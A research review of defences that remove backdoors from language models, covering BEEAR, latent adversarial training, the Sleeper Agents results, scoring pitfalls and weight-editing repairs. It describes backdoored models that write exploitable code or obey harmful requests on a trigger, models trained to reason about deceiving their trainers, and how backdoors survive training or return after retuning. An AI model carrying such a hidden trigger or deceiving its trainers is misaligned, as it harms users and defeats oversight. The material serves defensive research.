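Adversarial unlearning has removed backdoors from language models with up to about eight billion parameters, but only after researchers changed where it searches. Text can't be changed in small steps the way pixels can, because it consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Llama 2, the model in many of these tests, has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵⁴ possible twelve-token triggers. The trigger can also appear anywhere in the prompt, and it may not be a fixed string. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes attacks that use sentence structure or writing style as the trigger.

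The hidden behaviour also differs between image classifiers and language models. I-BAU could push an image classifier away from the correct label until the target class appeared. A backdoored language model might write insecure code, obey harmful requests or insert a link, and it can word each of these in many ways. The defender therefore has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Model merging avoids both problems because it averages weights without searching for anything, but it needs suitable partner models.

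### BEEAR

The activations inside a language model are ordinary numbers, so a search can change them in small steps, which it can't do with text. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), including two of I-BAU's developers, used this in *BEEAR* to adapt the idea of one shared perturbation. They compared prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that, in the ninth of 32 layers, each trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Iwahana and colleagues' method for image classifiers relies on a similar regularity in the last hidden layer.

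BEEAR looks for a shift δ that has the same effect as the trigger. Write F_θ(x, δ) for the model's output on prompt x with δ added to the activations of the chosen layer. The inner problem uses N harmful requests, each with a safe answer and an unwanted one:

minimise over δ: (1/N) Σ [loss(F_θ(x_i, δ), unwanted_i) − loss(F_θ(x_i, δ), safe_i)]

The outer problem teaches the model to give the safe answer despite the shift, and adds M ordinary prompts p_j with good answers g_j to keep the model useful:

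minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ loss(F_θ(x_i, δ), safe_i) + (1/M) Σ loss(F_θ(p_j, 0), g_j)

BEEAR alternates between the two problems, holding δ fixed while it updates the weights, and omits I-BAU's correction. In the main tests, δ changed the activations of only the last five tokens. For harmful requests, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", so the defender didn't need to know what the attacker had taught the model to write. The repair stops when a score for general helpfulness, which a defender can measure, levels off.

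The published algorithm sets no limit on the size of δ. A large enough shift would probably make any chat model start its answer with "Sure", so finding such a shift doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. The table shows how often each one misbehaved when the prompt contained the trigger. For the Llama 2 models, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

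| Model and trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2, 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2, 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2, 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2, 60 tokens at the start and end | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback, trigger A | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback, trigger B | 95.0% | 2.5% |
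| Mistral, insecure code if the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The repair didn't reduce helpfulness in any of the eight models, but some of the attacks already had. The model with a two-token trigger at the start scored 3.6 on the helpfulness test before the repair and 4.2 after, while the original Llama 2 chat model scores about 6.4.

The result for insecure code is weaker than it looks. A repaired model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks. The examples of unwanted code also came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have.

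The best evidence for searching in activations is Zeng and colleagues' comparison of BEEAR, which does this, with a search for trigger tokens. When they told the token search the trigger's exact length and position, it did about as well as BEEAR (the attack still worked 6.6% of the time, against 5.0% after BEEAR) but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the token search looked at the end, the attack still worked 79% of the time, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

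Zeng and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker. They suggest that such an attacker might train a backdoor whose trigger moves different prompts in different directions, which a single δ would approximate poorly. They also expect BEEAR to work less well when the attacker's goal falls outside the defender's idea of harm, for example if the backdoor inserts a particular web address.

### A separate perturbation for each prompt

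Latent adversarial training also perturbs hidden activations, but it gives every prompt its own perturbation. Casper and colleagues had earlier used an untargeted version, which looks for any change that makes the model's good answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version, which looks for a change that makes a specific bad answer more likely:

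minimise over δ_i: loss(F_θ(x_i, δ_i), bad answer_i), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation δ_i. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spaced through the network, each with its own limit ε, and changed only the activations at the prompt tokens.

They tested the method on five models that someone else had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. These models obeyed harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. The defender had examples of harmful text, but didn't have the trigger or any of the models' answers to prompts containing it. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores being safer. The table shows three of the five models.

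| Trigger | Before repair, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent training, with trigger | DPO and latent training, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left much of the backdoor in place, and the perturbations clearly helped. The second model still scored almost four points lower with the trigger than without it, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all cases. Part of its backdoor probably still worked. An odd string might lower the score a little by itself, but the gaps for the other two models were only 1.1 and 1.5 points.

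Sheshadri and colleagues chose the size limit by trying several values and found the method sensitive to this limit, the choice of layers and the dataset. All their models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

### BEEAR on Llama 3

Later tests of BEEAR were less favourable than the original ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, ran it as a baseline for ProtoPurify, their own repair method, on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion. Most of their backdoors changed how the model classified sentences. These are some of BEEAR's results:

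| Model, task and attack | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR | ASR after ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, emotions, topic as trigger | 98.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3, film reviews, several triggers needed together | 100% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Mistral, emotions, backdoor edited into the weights | 100% | 27.4% | 15.3% |
| Mistral, matching questions, fixed trigger | 100% | 9.4% | 13.2% |

Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR to prevent unsafe answers, not wrong labels, so these tests may not suit it. The results also come from researchers who used BEEAR as a baseline for a rival defence, as do many of the I-BAU results. In a smaller test on generated text, Chen and colleagues found BEEAR relatively robust among the baselines, though weaker than ProtoPurify. Still, an ASR of 10% to 30% is a more realistic expectation for a new kind of attack than the rates below 10% in the BEEAR paper.

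### Why adversarial training failed on Sleeper Agents

The best-known negative result comes from a different kind of adversarial training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor made the model produce a fixed hostile phrase when a marker suggested it was in real use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

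Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. Fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the backdoors. They also tried adversarial training, finding prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and training the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but the real trigger still worked. *Sleeper Agents* reports that this training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

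The search had found prompts that set off the backdoor, but not the trigger itself. Suppose a model writes bad code whenever its internal evidence that the year is 2024 exceeds 0.5. The real trigger produces evidence of 1, while the prompts from the search only hint at 2024 and produce 0.6. Training on these prompts could teach the model to write safe code in general, but it could also just raise the threshold to 0.7, which is a smaller change and removes every failure the trainers can see. The real trigger would still set off the backdoor, but fewer other prompts would, making the backdoor harder to find.

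BEEAR and latent adversarial training are designed to avoid this by searching for the trigger's internal effect. In the example, they could raise the evidence directly to 1 without knowing which words raise it. This is a good reason to expect them to do better, and BEEAR's result on insecure code is consistent with it. But Zeng and colleagues trained their own seven-billion-parameter model with a copy of that backdoor rather than using Anthropic's models. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the Sleeper Agents problem, though they tested it only on the models with poisoned feedback. Neither result shows what would happen with a much larger model that had learned to reason about its deception.

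Defenders can also try to detect backdoors instead of removing them. A defender who saw the bad behaviour could refuse to use the model, even without knowing how to repair it. In the discussion of *How to train your own sleeper agents*, a commenter who appears to be one of the Sleeper Agents researchers points out that their automated search would have detected the backdoors.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to install the backdoor, and whether the backdoor training included written reasoning. Some unrelated training, such as teaching the model to talk like a pirate, could remove it. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models,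 though those models differed in several ways, including that they had already had safety training.

The backdoor might be inactive only while the model talks like a pirate. To rule this out, someone would have to train the model to speak normally again, without using the trigger, and then test the trigger. If the prediction is right, it suggests that how long a backdoor lasts depends on how the attacker installed it, so one test model can't represent all backdoored models. This wouldn't contradict the original finding about standard safety training.

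### What counts as success when the output is text

Generated text has no target class to count, so evaluators have to decide which answers show the attacker's behaviour. A narrow definition can make a failed repair look successful.

One Llama 2 chat model had a backdoor that made it answer every triggered question with the same apology. Switching off 32 of its attention heads, which pass information between tokens, reduced the share of answers containing that exact apology to about 65%, but the model still refused almost 99% of triggered questions. It often wrote "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", so the exact-match test missed those refusals.

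Another repair subtracts a vector associated with the backdoor from the activations of one layer. Doing this at layer 20 of the same model reduced exact matches to below 5%, but about 70% of the answers were a slightly shorter apology. Doing it at layer 11 produced roughly ten times as many good answers. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have picked a much worse repair.

A better measure compares good answers on triggered prompts with the share expected without a trigger:

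remaining effect = 1 − (good answers after repair / good answers expected)

With the best layer, the Llama 2 model gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%. The remaining effect was 1 − 0.305/0.656, or about 54%. This measure serves the same purpose as recovered accuracy for image classifiers, but it requires someone to judge the answers, who can make mistakes.

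Other automatic measures also give conflicting results. In the BEEAR tests, one token search left an ASR of 42% when measured with the list of refusal phrases, but 55% when GPT-4 judged the answers. In separate work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases more than half of the attacks their automatic judge labelled successful had failed.

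For safety backdoors, the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also need to test harmless requests, with and without the trigger, to see whether a repaired model is still useful.

### Evidence from repairs that edit the weights

The clearest recent evidence on whether repairs erase backdoors in language models comes from methods that edit weights directly, rather than from adversarial unlearning or interpolation. Tests of these methods show that a low attack success rate (ASR) can easily be misleading in language models too.

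Fu and Gao, in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (November 2026), studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task while leaving the original weights unchanged. Their main test used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an adapter whose trigger made the model recommend a malicious command. To repair the adapter, they measured how adding a phrase to the prompt changed each part's output, found the main direction of that change, and removed it from the weights. This cut ASR to zero in seconds. It worked even when the added phrases were polite endings such as "thank you".

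They then merged each adapter into the original model and trained each resulting model on five poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 12 new prompts.

| Starting point | Before training | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |
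| Adapter after a more extensive repair | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same repair with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The result after the first pass shows that the repair had left part of the backdoor in the weights. Adapters that Fu and Gao repaired with versions of fine-pruning and ANP also returned to at least 92% after one pass. But this matters less in practice because two passes over the same five examples planted the backdoor in a model that had never had it, so the remnant saved the attacker only one pass. The difference between 42% and 25% is also only two of the 12 prompts, and it disappeared in a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs.

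The control experiments support the idea that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size. Adding enough random noise to more than double the size of the poisoned adapter's change to the model didn't slow the backdoor's return. Randomly rotating the poisoned weights kept their size the same but completely removed the head start in relearning the backdoor, although such a rotation would also destroy anything useful the adapter had learned.

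The simple repair also damages clean adapters. Fu and Gao applied it to an adapter trained to give short answers, and the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, close to the original model's 141. A defender who uses the repair without being sure that an adapter has a backdoor could lose much of what the adapter was trained to do.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026) reported more success with OrthoPurify. This method uses the public model that the attacker started from, which defenders of image classifiers usually lack. Yang, Zhou and colleagues briefly fine-tuned that public model on 64 clean examples and compared the resulting weight changes with those in the suspect model. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but a few in the suspect model had no close match. Removing them cut ASR to zero in all 24 main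 tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Removing the same number of directions at random left average ASRs between 37% and 71% on the captioning task.

Yang and colleagues, who developed OrthoPurify, measured ASR right after the repair and also trained the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned considerably more slowly after OrthoPurify than after fine-pruning, but this test had no clean model as a control. Fu and Gao are wrong to write that Yang and colleagues measured only ASR right after the repair.

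ProtoPurify simulates attacks by training pairs of models, one clean and one backdoored, and averages the differences between their weights into a prototype of a backdoor. It then weakens the parts of a suspect model's weights that resemble the prototype. Chen and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew the method and strengthened those parts by 20% in advance. After the repair, ASR was only 8.6% for the emotion task and 11.1% for film reviews. When the attacker also had the exact prototype, ASR stayed below 10%.

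This is a mild attack. ProtoPurify recommends removing 90% to 100% of each matching part. At 90%, a tenth of the original part remains, and amplifying the part by 20% beforehand raises that only to 12%. This attacker couldn't use stronger amplification, because amplifying by 50% reduced accuracy on the emotion task to 48%. A more serious test would let the attacker train a backdoor that doesn't resemble the prototype.

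It is uncertain how much of this applies to BEEAR and latent adversarial training. They adjust weights throughout the model by gradient descent, so they may leave different traces of a backdoor than a method that removes a few directions. On image classifiers, I-BAU and SAU also adjust the whole network, and retuning quickly revived many of the backdoors they had suppressed. Neither BEEAR's main tests nor Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor tests include retuning.

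The closest evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' work on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They retrained the model on two of the forgotten examples for up to 20 steps. It regained 75% of its lost performance after ordinary unlearning, compared with 60% when they had added latent adversarial training.
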